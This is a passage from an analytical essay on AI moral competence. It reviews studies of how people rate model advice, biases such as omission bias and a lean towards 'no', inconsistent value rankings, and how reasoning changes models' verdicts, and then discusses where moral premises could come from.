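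### Do people think models give good moral advice?

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by more capable ones, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the "Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in the ratings for nuance.

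This is good evidence that the advice appealed to people, but Dillion and colleagues had no independent measure of whether it was right. Part of its appeal may come from how the model writes. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and preferred GPT-4's to those of human writers. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds that the model's style may explain this preference. The human writers were also undergraduates, so GPT-4 was being compared with weaker writers than Appiah.

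Disagreement with people doesn't show that a model is wrong either. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to models and to 285 Americans. In nine of them, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as when deciding whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than the people, which may be an improvement.

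### Errors that need no answer key

Researchers can test models for inconsistency, as psychologists test people. If a model's answer on whether an act is permissible changes when someone rewords the question, at least one answer is wrong. In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models tended to answer "no" with either wording, so their advice sometimes flipped. People showed no such bias. The result held in a third study, with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

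The models also showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, more strongly than people did. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do it and the driver can stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should ask the friend in the first version and let him go ahead in the second. The eight main models chose inaction in both versions of 6 to 55 per cent of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers tested separately, did so in 18 per cent.

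Those rates come from scenarios that the researchers selected as likely to bring out the bias. On other scenarios, the eight models averaged about 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on the selected ones. A person can also choose inaction twice without contradicting herself. A driver might consistently think that it isn't her place to interfere, and many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The bias towards "no" is therefore clearer evidence of error than omission bias is.

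Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the way developers turn a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that, in their fourth study, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version with only pre-training had neither. By adjusting the model towards answers that people liked, developers gave it a fault that people don't have. An AI that learns from people's preferences can therefore make worse moral judgments than those people do.

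Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for another kind of inconsistency. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two acts was morally worse, where each act violated a different principle, such as loyalty or fairness. If a model picks disloyalty as worse than unfairness, unfairness as worse than disrespect, and disrespect as worse than disloyalty, its choices can't follow a single ranking of how bad the violations are. Each model compared the acts in six sets, once with the options in each order, which gave 60 sets of choices.

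In 36 of the 60 cases, a model's choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly, meaning that it gave the higher-ranked violation a probability of at least 50 per cent in every pair. That probability was at least 90 per cent in every pair in only eight cases. Swapping the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better when they can reason.

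When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Reporting only the averages would have made these models seem to agree with people and hidden how much their verdicts depend on the order of the options.

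Consistency is a weak test, since Gerald could pass it, but using it doesn't require treating any group's verdicts as the right answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recommends structural tests for this reason, noting that a human standard doesn't work well when people's values differ.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) think, in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, that recent research has been too pessimistic. They used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models discussed 100 of these dilemmas, their answers met 68 to 72 per cent of the philosophers' criteria. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, the lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the criteria.

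This shows that a model's open-ended answer can leave out considerations that the model can identify. But four much smaller models did almost as well, with lists that covered 81 to 86 per cent. Either even small models can identify most of what matters in these dilemmas, or the automated grader compared the lists too leniently. In both cases, listing the considerations does not distinguish a good moral judge from a poor one. A good judge must also weigh them, and the experiments with reworded questions suggest that models do this less dependably.

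### Reasoning beyond the sources

So far the AI has mostly repeated or combined what people think. Reasoning might take it further. Suppose that it has learnt about right and wrong only from Gerald and his friends, who hold that:

1. It is wrong to humiliate someone who can't answer back.
2. Servants can't answer back.
3. There is nothing wrong with humiliating a servant.

The first two claims imply that the third is false. An AI could notice this even if none of the friends had, and correctly conclude that humiliating a servant is wrong, though all its sources denied it.

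But the AI could also restore consistency by deciding that the first claim applies only to gentlemen. Logic alone doesn't determine which change to make. To reject the third claim rather than restrict the first, the AI needs some reason to think that a person's rank is irrelevant, and that is an evaluative judgement. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their verdicts until they fit together, depends on such judgements about which beliefs deserve more trust. If Gerald's friends are the only source, restricting the first claim may even fit better with everything else they say, but it would no longer do so if the sources included the writings of a few servants.

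Experiments also suggest that reasoning has mixed effects. Lee and colleagues asked the eight models to state a general moral principle before they answered. On average, the models then chose inaction in both versions 21 per cent of the time instead of 30, and answered consistently 68 per cent of the time instead of 64. But they also intervened in both versions more often, 11 per cent of the time instead of 6. In the deer example, intervening in both versions means asking the friend to put the deer down when he is waiting and stopping him when he is about to do it. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did much worse after stating a principle, choosing inaction in both versions 90 per cent of the time instead of 49.

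Reasoning may also change which moral view a model favours. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the trolley cases 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, an early model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4o advised pulling the switch 41.5 per cent of the time and never advised pushing the man off the footbridge. o1-mini advised pulling the switch 99.2 per cent of the time and pushing the man 40.1 per cent of the time. Singer might see this as reasoning overcoming an irrelevant aversion, while someone who trusts the aversion would see reasoning leading the model away from something it had learnt correctly. The two models also had different training, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

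### Where the starting points come from

Every moral argument the AI makes needs an evaluative premise or a reason to do without one. The AI can't get such premises from consistency alone, because a set of principles can be both consistent and cruel.

If the premises come from people's verdicts, the AI's conclusions depend on those people's sensitivity, however many steps of reasoning come between. If rationalists are right that some moral principles are self-evident, the AI might know them by understanding them, even if it first read them in human books. Similarly, a student who learns arithmetic from a teacher stops relying on the teacher's word once she can see for herself that the answers are right. If *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* is right that non-moral facts can support a moral belief directly, the AI might infer that Colin acted wrongly from how he treated the junior. On these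 last two views, an AI that had learnt from people could gain its own access to moral value without feeling anything.

*Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* would rule this out, since it holds that all substantive evaluative knowledge rests on emotion. Even so, an AI without emotions could find out things that no person knows. Omar can use his spectrometer to work out the colour of a nebula too faint for anyone to see in colour, because he has calibrated it on things people can see. In the same way, an AI could apply what it has learnt about exploitation to ten thousand contracts no one has time to read, and find unfair terms nobody has noticed. It would have much more trouble with a kind of wrong that nobody has ever responded to. Omar could measure ultraviolet light, but he would have no human colour word for it, and he could not learn from people's reactions, however carefully he studied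 them, that he had left a colour out.
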